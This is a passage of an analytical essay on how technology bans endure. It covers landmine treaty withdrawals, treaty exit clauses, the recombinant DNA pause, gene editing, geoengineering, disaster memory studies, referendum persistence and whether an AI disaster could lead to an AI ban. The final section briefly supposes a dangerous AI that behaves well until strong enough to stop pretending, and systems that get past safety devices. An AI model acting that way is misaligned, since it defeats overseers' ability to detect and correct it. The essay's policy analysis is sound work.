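All five gave the danger from Russia as their reason. In March 2025, the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025) recommended leaving. The ministers wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" over weapons. They did not claim that mines had become less harmful to civilians, and they promised to keep obeying the other laws of war.

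Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said in *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* that the country faced no immediate military threat, but that it had a long border with a state outside the treaty and had seen how that state wages war. Finland would keep its mines in storage during peacetime. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, lists several causes of the Finnish reversal, including Finland's demography and economy and political change in both Finland and the United States. It gives most weight to what Finns had learned about Russian strategy and tactics from the war in Ukraine.

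Destroying the old mines did little to make the decision last. Finland finished destroying a stockpile of one million in 2015, and Poland destroyed a similar number by 2016, according to *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Finland now plans to buy another million for about €100 million, or about €100 each, and to have them by 2028 (*Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин*, The Moscow Times, 2026). *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) adds that the government is moving to restart production at home. Mines are cheap and simple to make, so a country can replace them much faster than demolished reactors, which take a decade or more.

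On the eve of Poland's exit from the Ottawa Convention, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the army could mine the eastern border within 48 hours if a threat emerged, according to Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026).

The treaty constrained these governments until they left. They debated the question in parliament, gave notice and waited six months. In *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs said the exit made it possible to start planning for mines again.

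Ukraine could not leave in the same way. The treaty allows withdrawal on six months' notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends remains bound until the conflict is over. Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines since 2022 and received more from the United States in 2024. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty, and the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. The rule against leaving in wartime kept Ukraine legally bound but did not stop it from using mines.

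The five exits have also created problems for states that stayed. Sweden interprets the treaty strictly, according to FOI, and now has to work out how its soldiers can fight alongside Finns who use mines.

Most members have stayed in the treaty. Norway, which also borders Russia, has not moved to leave, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 162 countries are still bound. But most of them have no hostile army on their border. Finland and Poland were a harder test because they gave up mines despite having real military uses for them. They took them back when they felt threatened. Tokugawa Japan abandoned its restraint over guns under similar pressure.

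### Restraint without a signature

Abramson's account of American policy shows how a weapon can become disreputable even in a country that never banned it. The United States refused to join the landmine treaty because it wanted mines for the Korean peninsula. But for about 25 years it made no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none of the kind the treaty prohibits until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

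Part of this restraint came from presidential policy and part from something close to a taboo. Campaigners had made mines shameful, and an American government that used them would have embarrassed its allies, nearly all of whom had signed the treaty banning them. Such a taboo can restrain states that would never accept a treaty, but it is easier to abandon than a treaty. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo that ended the limits on where American forces may use mines and left the choice of time and place to commanders. Finland, as a treaty member, had needed a vote in parliament and six months' notice to withdraw.

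A treaty therefore slows a government that wants to leave and forces it to defend the decision in public. A taboo depends on people still feeling that the act is wrong, and that feeling can fade without anyone having to give notice.

### How states leave treaties

Finke compared the exit terms of agreements on arms, climate and the ozone layer to see what a treaty limiting AI might borrow from them. The table below adds the chemical weapons and landmine treaties.

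| Agreement | Planned length | Notice for leaving | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 | 3 months | North Korea in 2003, though many states do not accept that it left |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
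| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Unlimited | 90 days | Nobody |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Unlimited | 6 months, but not during a war | Five states, 2025–26 |
| New START (US and Russian nuclear arms), 2010 | 10 years, extended by 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended its part in 2023; expired in 2026 |
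| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months, but not during a war | Nobody |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X of the treaty sets three.)

The arms treaties are quite easy to leave. An earlier study of 86 international agreements, cited by Finke, found that roughly 70 per cent required more than four months' notice of withdrawal, but the biological, chemical and nuclear non-proliferation treaties all require less. A departing state normally has to cite "extraordinary events" that have put its highest interests at risk, but it judges for itself whether they have. When the United States left the missile treaty, it cited the risk of attack by terrorists and rogue states.

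Such clauses may be necessary to get powerful states to sign. They also mean that a treaty described as having unlimited duration lasts only as long as its most important members want it to.

None of the agreements Finke surveyed sets conditions for declaring the danger over and ending the ban for everyone. This matters little for biological weapons, since hardly anyone expects them to become safe. But when people hope to use a banned technology one day, members without an agreed test may disagree about whether the ban can end yet.

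Rivals have also found it hard to agree on limiting a weapon before they both have it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several studies of the years after 1944, when governments seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body. The body would have owned the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The American version, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. One of the studies argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb. The treaty restricted those states but let the superpowers keep their own arsenals.

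### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists have sometimes tried to stop dangerous work before governments became involved. In 1939 the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret so that Germany could not use them. A French team published anyway. Most American physicists later complied, but in 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that papers on fission had vanished from the journals and concluded that the Americans were building a bomb. Hatz cites a study that judged Szilárd's success "limited or ambiguous" at best. War was the main obstacle, because physicists who kept quiet had to worry about those working for the enemy.

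Biologists had more success thirty-five years later, in peacetime. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered bacterium could escape and spread disease. In July 1974 eleven leading scientists, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better. The request was not legally binding, but as far as anyone knows researchers complied.

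In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with laboratory safeguards matched to the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these decisions into detailed rules in June 1976. Restrictions had thus replaced the moratorium after seven months, or after nearly two years if one counts until the rules appeared.

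Those who broke the new rules could lose their government grants. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to isolate the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that officials had not yet approved. The researchers destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, and the press later reported the episode. From the late 1970s, as experiments continued without any sign of harm, officials steadily relaxed the rules.

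Commercial interest was already strong during the pause. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months after Berg's letter. But a researcher who waited expected to lose months at most, and the main competitors were waiting too. Nobody knows whether the agreement would have lasted five years with companies forming to use the technique.

### Heritable gene editing

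Biologists reached a looser understanding about edits to human embryos that the resulting children would pass on. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to try such edits until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. Many countries already had laws against them.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A third child was born the following year. He had told several foreign scientists about the project beforehand, and none of them warned the public. The project became public because journalists found out and He wanted recognition.

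Scientists condemned He almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China added a specific offence to its criminal code, and the change took effect in 2021. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly allowed it. The violation led governments to strengthen the rule, and no other laboratory had to copy He to keep up.

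The position at the start of 2026 was less settled than this suggests. National bans remained, and in 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. But that year at least two American start-ups announced plans to develop the technique, and one, Preventive, had raised about $30 million. The American barrier is a clause in the annual spending law that stops the drug regulator from considering applications, so Congress has to renew it every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause from its draft, but the full committee put it back.

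People could also disagree about whether the 2015 condition has been met. Researchers can measure how often an editing tool makes mistakes, but nobody has said who would decide whether a social consensus exists, or how large it would have to be.

### Solar geoengineering

The taboo on geoengineering research lasted much longer than the DNA pause. AI Impacts dates the idea to 1974 and the end of the taboo to 2006, 32 years later. Many climate scientists feared that even discussing geoengineering would give governments an excuse not to cut emissions. But in a 2006 paper, Paul Crutzen argued that emission cuts were going so badly that the world might need a fallback.

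Crutzen had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, so colleagues could not easily dismiss him. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the retitled version of Korzekwa's post, argues that scientific communities are small and that prestigious individuals have great influence in them. The jump in publications after Crutzen's paper fits this argument, though it must have started from a very low number. Researchers were apparently already interested and were waiting for someone respected to go first.

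Outdoor experiments remained much harder to carry out. A Harvard team planned to release a small amount of material from a balloon and measure how it behaved. The team called off a test flight in Sweden in 2021, after objections from the Saami Council and environmental groups, and gave up the project in 2024. AI Impacts points out that opponents say nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but researchers lack the evidence partly because opponents have stopped the experiments.

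People outside the profession had less to lose from its disapproval. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission, and the Mexican government announced a ban in response. Tennessee outlawed geoengineering in 2024 and Florida in 2025. Supporters of these laws often acted on conspiracy theories about aircraft trails, which had little to do with the scientists' original worry.

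AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering on a useful scale would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which many governments could afford. None has tried it, but the taboo has not been seriously tested, because no government has yet been desperate enough to want to cool the planet alone.

### Why some promises were easier to keep

| Case | Can others see a violation? | What does a violator gain? | Agreed end | Whose agreement matters |
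|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Rarely, because the laboratories look civilian | A secret weapon that is hard to use | None | Almost every state |
| Chemical weapons | Declared stocks yes, small hidden ones no | An advantage in local wars or assassinations | None | Almost every state |
| Landmines | Usually, once someone lays them | A cheap border defence | None | Each state facing a hostile army |
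| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Usually, when researchers publish | A few months' lead | Review at a conference | The few laboratories with the technique |
| Heritable gene editing | Only if someone talks or tests the child | Fame, and perhaps paying customers | Safety and social consensus | Every capable laboratory and fertility clinic |
| Geoengineering research | Yes, when researchers publish | Early credit in a new field | None | A small field led by a few well-known people |

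Conditions strongly favoured the pause in recombinant DNA research, because few laboratories could do the work, their scientists knew one another, and they lost little by waiting. The pause is therefore a good model for stopping work quickly, but a weak one for keeping it stopped for decades.

A small group that can agree quickly can also change its mind quickly. Crutzen reopened geoengineering research without a vote, whereas no single biologist could have repealed the Chinese law against implanting edited embryos. AI Impacts concludes that norms restrain people best when they support enforceable rules. Comparing He and Crutzen supports this, since He went to prison and Crutzen started a field, although they had done very different things.

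Whether a ban lasts seems to depend more on what a violator stands to gain than on whether others can see the violation. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for years, but the United States did not return to making such weapons, even after Yeltsin admitted the programme existed, because it had never thought it needed them. Russia used mines openly, and this led five of its neighbours to reverse their decisions to give up mines. Better inspections would not have kept Finland in the mine ban, since it left openly and gave its reasons.

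## How fear fades and laws persist

By the time Germany closed its last reactors, the phase-out law had outlasted much of the fear behind it. Separate studies have found that people act on the memory of a disaster for a few years or decades, and that a law usually stays in force once it has passed. Hardly any of this research concerns banned technologies, and most of what we know comes from floods, plane crashes and American state ballots, so applying it to bans takes some guesswork.

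### Villages on the Vltava

*How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) uses where medieval villagers chose to build as evidence of how long they stayed wary of rivers after a great flood.

The researchers picked seven extreme floods of the Vltava, which runs through Prague, between 1118 and 1845. The river normally carries about 145 cubic metres of water a second through the city, but in an extreme flood it can carry more than 4,000. They used written records and archaeological finds to date the founding of 1,293 towns and villages in the Vltava basin and the rest of what is now the Czech Republic. They measured how high each one stood above the nearest watercourse, and compared settlements founded in the 25 years before a flood with those founded afterwards.

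In the first 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements higher above the water than before. In the next 25 years, they founded them at about the old height again, and a larger sample covering another 50 years showed no further change. The researchers concluded that caution depended on living witnesses and disappeared by the second generation.

The figure of 25 years is approximate because the study compared periods of that length. Caution that lasted fifteen or thirty-five years might have produced a similar pattern. Another problem is that heights also rose after floods in the control region, and by more than in the Vltava basin. The researchers reply that many of these floods hit much of Central Europe, which is plausible but leaves the study without a proper comparison group.

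People also had reasons to build by a river even if they hadn't forgotten its floods. They needed water every day and might see a great flood once in several generations, and the safer sites filled up as the population grew. In the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries, roughly 10 to 15 per cent of new settlements were in flood zones, even after major floods. A founder who remembered the last flood could still have decided that the water was worth the risk. People face much the same choice over a technology that is useful every day but causes a disaster once in a lifetime.

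### How quickly attention falls

Attention to modern disasters is easier to measure. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, counted daily views of English Wikipedia articles about earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people. They followed each article for 300 days and fitted this curve:

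*S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)*

Here *S(t)* is the number of views *t* days after the peak, as a share of the views on the peak day. The first term stands for people who soon lose interest. The second stands for people who stay interested, perhaps because they keep discussing the event. *C₁* and *C₂* set the size of the two groups, and *β* and *α* set how fast each one shrinks.

When *β* is about 0.4, its typical value, the number of passing visitors halves every 1.7 days. When *α* is about 0.3, views from the lasting group halve only with each tenfold increase in the time since the event, such as from day 10 to day 100. The lasting group overtakes the passing one after 10 or 11 days, and this hardly varied among the five kinds of event.

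A deadlier disaster does not seem to hold attention any better at first. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016), a study of air crashes, found no significant link between the number of deaths and how fast interest fell. For the biggest crashes, though, a higher early peak predicted more attention in the long run.

*Memory Remains* (García-Gavilanes, Mollgaard and colleagues, 2016) examined which old plane crashes people read about on Wikipedia when a new one happens. After a Germanwings co-pilot flew an airliner into a mountain in the Alps in 2015, views of the article on a 2001 crash in New York jumped, even though neither article linked to the other. Across the nine new crashes that drew the most readers, the boost was smaller for older crashes and had mostly disappeared for those more than about 45 years old. The researchers suggest that by then the people who were adults at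 the time of the old crash have died or forgotten it, or don't use Wikipedia.

The same study found that old crashes together gained about one and a half times as many views as the new crashes received. A new accident can therefore revive a fading memory, as Fukushima seems to have done for Italians who had rejected nuclear power after Chernobyl.

Page views are a poor measure of fear, however. Someone can refuse to fly for years without ever reading about a crash.

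### Paying for protection

Insurance costs money every year, so buying it is a better sign of whether people are still worried. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance across the United States and found that purchases jumped in the year after a large regional flood, then fell steadily back to their old level. In communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with flooded ones, purchases rose about a third as much. The pattern best fits a model in which people learn sensibly from each new flood but forget earlier ones, or never knew about them.

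After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, more people took out flood insurance. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, found that this rise had vanished after three years inside the official flood zone but lasted just outside it. People inside the zone already knew from the flood map that they were at risk. Those outside may have learned something new, since Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, found that the danger remained fairly high up to 250 metres beyond the boundary. If so, a disaster changes behaviour for longer when it reveals a risk people had misjudged than when it confirms one they already knew about.

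Fear also lasts longer when disasters repeat. Bellaver, Costantini and colleagues (2025), in *Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does*, studied about 550,000 mortgage-financed home sales in Italy between 2016 and 2024. A single flood did not lower prices in areas at risk, but repeated floods over the years did, by up to 4 per cent in the places that flooded most often. Nuclear power has had only a few famous accidents, decades apart, so people get far fewer reminders of the danger than they do from a river that floods every few years.

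### What witnesses have that records lack

Living memory lasts while witnesses are alive to describe what happened. After they die, the event survives in records such as chronicles, monuments and maps. Fanta and colleagues cite an estimate that living memory reaches back no more than three generations, slightly longer than their own result. They think the warning weakens well before the last witness dies. Witnesses' memories blur, young people may find the old stories ridiculous, and hearing about a flood is much less frightening than being in one.

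The commentary *How to Understand Behavioral Patterns in Big Data* describes a similar change as a curve that falls quickly at first and then slowly. In the model it discusses, conversation dominates the fast part and records sustain the slow part. For the biographies of well-known athletes, conversation dominated for 20 to 30 years, which is close to the figure from the Vltava. But the commentary treats this shift from conversation to records as only one possible mechanism for such a curve.

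Records preserve the facts without necessarily changing what people do. Gallagher (2014) points out that American homeowners make little use of information about floods from many years ago, even though detailed risk maps summarise the danger. Records may work better where people see them every day. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* describes 16 floods in two years, of which only the Magdalena Flood survived in public memory, possibly because German towns put flood marks and plaques for it on the walls of well-known buildings. Nobody did the same in Prague for the Candlemas Flood. Even when people remember a flood, they may still build on the land it covered.

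Remembered fear guides people's choices without police, but every generation has to acquire it again. A rule against building beside the river can work more reliably than witnesses or plaques because it binds even people who don't know why it exists. Anyone who wants to build there has to get the law changed, while people content with the law don't have to do anything. The founders of the Czech villages mostly had no such rule, because planners did not start recording flood zones systematically until the twentieth century.

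### Laws that barely passed

Counting old laws that are still in force does not show how much difference passing them made. Laws that pass are usually popular, and a popular policy might be in force today even if it had lost its first vote.

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford University, dealt with this problem by studying close referendums. His abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), describes a new dataset of more than 800 policies that American states have put to a vote since 1900, each with a result within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass.

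To test whether passing a measure makes it more likely to be in force decades later, researchers can compare measures that narrowly won a vote with ones that narrowly lost. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. If one measure wins with 50.5 per cent of the vote and a similar one loses with 49.5 per cent, the two electorates probably wanted much the same thing, and rain on polling day or a confusing ballot paper could have reversed either result. Over hundreds of votes such accidents should even out, so the narrow winners and losers will be alike, on average, in popularity, subject and cost. They will differ only in that the winners became law, so if more of the winners are in force decades later, passage must be the reason.

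Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a referendum makes a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in effect 20, 40 or even 100 years later. After a century, nearly 80 per cent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in effect. So were nearly 40 per cent of those that had narrowly failed, because their supporters had got them passed on a later attempt. Most of these later successes came in the first years or decades after the original vote, and the gap changed little after that.

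The best explanation for the result was that people lost interest. A question gets on to the ballot when people care about it unusually strongly, but their interest later drops back to normal, and few take the trouble to repeal what passed or revive what failed. The result was not explained by trivial laws that nobody bothers to repeal, since measures with large effects on public budgets lasted about as well as small ones. Freitas-Groff also did not find that people grew to like a policy once they had it.

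If that is right, forgetting also protects a ban. People stop fearing the technology, but they stop thinking about the law as well.

### What the referendums leave out

Policies were somewhat less persistent if they directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the campaign. This matters for bans on valuable technologies, because companies that could profit from repeal have an incentive to keep the subject in the news. Taxes and Acts of Congress were also less persistent in one respect, since proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form. Opponents of a ban could presumably do the same by asking for exceptions when they can't get repeal.

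Laws passed after a disaster may also have started with much wider support than these referendums did. In Freitas-Groff's simulation, passing a policy with more than 55 per cent support made about a quarter less difference after a century, because such policies would often have passed eventually anyway. This assumes fairly stable support. After a disaster, support may peak only briefly, in which case a country that hesitates for five years may never pass the law.

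The evidence for the longest periods is thinner. Only votes held before the early 1920s can have a 100-year record, and Americans then voted on a different range of subjects. The main sample is also domestic, and an American state that outlaws something does not usually risk invasion by a neighbour that allows it, a risk Finland feared when it gave up landmines. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums, but those are mostly domestic decisions too.

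A law can also remain in force while people ignore it, as Chinese smugglers did for much of the Ming maritime ban. Sometimes the government itself is slow to carry out the law. According to the Czech University of Life Sciences Prague, where the flood researchers worked, Louisiana's governor vowed after Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965 that nothing like it would happen in the state again. Congress approved new flood defences for the city within two months, but they were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina broke through in 2005. Nobody had repealed the policy, so a researcher who checked only the statutes would have counted it as a success.

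### When a rule is most exposed

A rule is repealed only if somebody brings repeal to a vote and wins. The chance of repeal in any one year is roughly the chance of a vote multiplied by the chance of winning it, and the two do not usually peak together. The numbers in this table are illustrative, but they are set so that about 78 per cent of rules would survive a century of public indifference, close to the share of narrowly passed rules that lasted that long.

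| Situation | Chance of a repeal vote in a year | Chance that repeal wins | Risk of repeal in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster recent, rule widely discussed | 10% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Fear gone, rule forgotten | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% |
| Fear gone, rule discussed again | 10% | 50% | 5% |

Just after the disaster, many people talk about the rule, but few would vote to end it. Support for repeal grows over the following decades as fear fades, though by then the subject rarely comes up. The rule is most at risk if something puts it back on the agenda after fear has faded. On these numbers, five years of such renewed attention carry about as much risk of repeal as a hundred years of indifference.

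A rule adopted because of a disaster should be most vulnerable from about 25 years after the event, when witnesses no longer shape public opinion, and mainly when a shortage, a foreign threat or a profitable new use gives people a reason to reconsider it. A second disaster would delay this by reviving the fear. People may never forget a rule that blocks something many of them want, as a ban on AI would. If they don't, the rule would become vulnerable as soon as the fear had gone.

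The earlier cases fit this only roughly. Italy took 39 years to reverse its decision to give up nuclear power and Belgium took 22, but Finland left the landmine treaty after 13 and a half years, with a war nearby.

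## Whether an AI disaster would lead to a ban

Most disasters don't lead to bans. People who want to halt AI development have put some hope in a warning shot, an AI-caused harm short of final catastrophe that could move people to act against the larger danger. Whether it would do so depends largely on whom people blame for the harm.

### The cultural plateau

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could still be around in a few thousand years even if AI might become able to destroy it. AI might stop improving because the science is too hard. Humanity might ban research into more powerful systems (a "cultural plateau"). Powerful systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight).

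Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so they multiply the chances of failure:

*P(destruction) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o)*

Here *t* is the chance that technical barriers stop AI, *c* the chance that a ban stops it, *a* the chance that alignment works and *o* the chance that oversight works, each given that the earlier ones have failed. In one example, a person who puts most faith in a ban sets the four values at 5, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, which makes the chance of destruction about 48 per cent. If that person set *c* to zero, it would be about 68 per cent.

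These values are only examples, and the paper gives no separate figure for how reliably a ban must hold. Its closest calculation is that if technical barriers and a ban together have at most an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight together must work at least 75 per cent of the time to keep the risk of destruction below 5 per cent.

A ban would have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years only if its risk of collapse were no more than about 0.07 per cent a year. Even a forgotten rule with a yearly risk of 0.25 per cent would have only about an 8 per cent chance of lasting that long. Cappelen and colleagues concede that none of their historical precedents has steered a technology for close to 1,000 years. A shorter ban might still help by giving researchers time to work on alignment and oversight.

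They are also unsure what a lasting ban could prohibit. Governments could allow present systems and forbid stronger ones, but the boundary would be fuzzy. They could outlaw machine learning altogether, or even programming languages, but everyone would lose much more.

### Which accidents might lead to one

A ban faces three obstacles: many people don't believe that AI threatens humanity, governments and companies want what it offers, and anyone who stops alone is still exposed to the risk from rivals. An accident could persuade the doubters, and could also help rivals agree by giving them all the same obvious thing to forbid.

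Larger accidents are more likely to cause a ban but less likely to happen. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a small accident has a 90 per cent chance of happening and a 1 per cent chance of leading to a ban if it happens, while a large one has a 5 per cent chance of happening and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a ban. The small accident then adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a ban, and the large one adds 2.5. Because each small accident adds so little, a world with many of them might never get a ban.

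According to Cappelen and colleagues, even a large accident would lead to a ban only if an AI system had clearly caused it and it was hard to believe that a small change to the system would have prevented it. People will be tempted to blame human error or to think that engineers can remove the faulty part.

The precedents they cite are mixed. The end of airships after the Hindenburg disaster is a doubtful case, and nuclear accidents led to bans in only some countries. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, yet no country has given up cars or everything that pollutes the air.

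They conclude from this that safety research could do harm by preventing an accident that would have led to a ban. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, and a safety device that stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident or a near miss into a ban. People who follow this advice would blame an accident on the whole AI industry, not just one careless firm. They might also prefer laws that make companies pay for damage afterwards to laws that require a licence before release.

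In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a related argument, using the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. If AI is also certain to fail, precautions that delay the first failure could make it worse. The argument assumes that failure is certain and that small failures would cause people to stop. If companies repair the fault and carry on, an early failure does not prevent a later one.

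Critics have objected to accident leveraging on moral grounds. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes a regulator who enforces safety rules loosely in the hope of an accident that will win support for a ban. This regulator would be using the victims merely as a means to help others. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they proposed only working hard after an accident happens, not causing accidents or allowing them in any morally important sense. This answers only part of the objection, because in their original paper they say that liability laws would be less likely than licences to prevent accidents, and count this as a possible reason to prefer liability laws.

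Vredenburgh also points out that some dangers build up without causing an accident that would serve as a warning. Banks can run down their reserves for years before a financial crisis, while each small failure passes harmlessly because other banks lend to the one in trouble. AI could gradually weaken institutions in the same way, and the first failure anyone noticed might be catastrophic.

### A ban driven by job losses

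Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, share the moral objection and add practical ones. Companies that profit from AI could describe an accident that killed a few people as a technical glitch. After a near-extinction, it might be too late to regain control. There may also be no warning shot, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

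They would rather use anger about lost jobs to win a ban. Rapid automation would put many people out of work at once, and some would not retrain because they would expect AI to take their next job too. Unions could organise these people across borders, and small businesses and employers' groups might join them if AI threatened their finances. Workers would demand a freeze on AI to protect their jobs, and the freeze would incidentally protect humanity.

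The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear slowly, people find new ones, governments calm discontent with small concessions, and those left behind may blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that AI safety advocates might support faster automation for a time and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They admit that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, raise the risk of war and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. They also acknowledge that nobody would trust a campaign against automation from people who had helped to speed it up, so some advocates would have to encourage automation while others organised the opposition. The plan could fail if the public found out.

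In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they know of no good case in which labour unrest permanently ended automation in an industry. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, failed. The best counterexample they offer is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a 1949 law. They trace the law to worries about automation, although its text cites the danger of fire. The law shows how long a forgotten rule can last, but other places gain no military or economic lead over New Jersey by letting drivers pump their own petrol.

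This is their strongest objection, because a ban won by European workers would not bind the United States or China, and unemployed Americans have little influence on Chinese policy. Rapid automation would also make the economy more dependent on AI, so a ban would become more expensive just as more people wanted it. Sterri and Skjelbred may have found a larger source of anger than accidents, but they have not shown how that anger would produce a worldwide rule.

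### A pandemic nobody can trace

In 2026, supporters of a halt posted a framework that lists eight conditions a warning shot would have to meet. The table applies them to a pandemic that someone started with help from AI.

| Condition | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Uncertain, though safeguards on AI models are imperfect |
| Timely | It comes while people can still act | Uncertain; governments might be overwhelmed while AI work continued |
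| Visceral | People feel the harm | Yes |
| Sudden | The harm comes quickly enough to stand out | Yes |
| Unexpected | It surprises people who thought AI was safe | Probably |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Doubtful |
| Backlash | It turns people against developing AI | Doubtful |
| Available response | Well-placed people have a policy ready | Yes, but better defences against disease would compete with limits on AI |

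Suddenness matters because people get used to harm that grows gradually. Armed robots have appeared in war and policing one step at a time, and no single step has caused a worldwide outcry.

A pandemic would easily be frightening enough to lead to a ban, but investigators might never establish where it came from. Scientists still argue about the origin of COVID-19, and nobody has settled where the 1918 influenza began. Even if investigators proved that a person had made the germ, it might show no sign that AI had helped. The AI company's records might show that it had, but the company might not have kept them or might prefer to keep quiet. The culprit could also have used a model that no company was monitoring.

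Even if investigators did trace the outbreak to AI, people would still want a vaccine, and AI might be the quickest way to design one. Governments might then spend more on AI to detect new outbreaks and screen orders for synthetic DNA. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a halt, expects AI companies to make a similar case. They could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better defence.

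The page uses COVID-19 as its precedent. Before the pandemic, some biologists warned about gain-of-function research, in which laboratories make viruses more infectious or deadly. Afterwards, many experts thought a laboratory leak was at least a possible cause. Few laboratories did this work, so a ban would have disrupted little, but in August 2025 the research was still going on around the world with few limits.

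### The case for a harsh reaction

COVID-19 may be the wrong comparison for an AI disaster, because most people treated it as a natural disaster. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the public would react differently if it had a company to blame. No deaths have been conclusively linked to the accident at Three Mile Island, yet the regulation that followed made new American reactors uneconomic. According to the post, something close to a shutdown of AI research would follow if journalists could blame millions of deaths on a large technology company's AI laboratory. It compares the likely response to the one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included a new government department, much larger intelligence budgets and a war against a country that was not responsible.

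If Anyone Builds It argues that politicians who already wanted a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could use a disaster caused by a much weaker system to push for one. It compares this to the September 11 attacks, which gave some American officials an excuse to overthrow the government of Iraq, as they already wanted to do, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. On this view, how governments respond depends less on the facts of the disaster than on who has a plan ready.

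Readers of the LessWrong post raised several problems. One imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, with experts disagreeing over whether to blame an AI that broke into the control systems, human hackers, terrorists or an accident. The evidence would point to AI only a year after the news broke. Another reader thought a government might keep ordinary people from buying powerful chips while its favoured laboratories carried on. A third agreed that a large disaster would lead to strong rules, but thought small disasters were more likely and expected them to change little.

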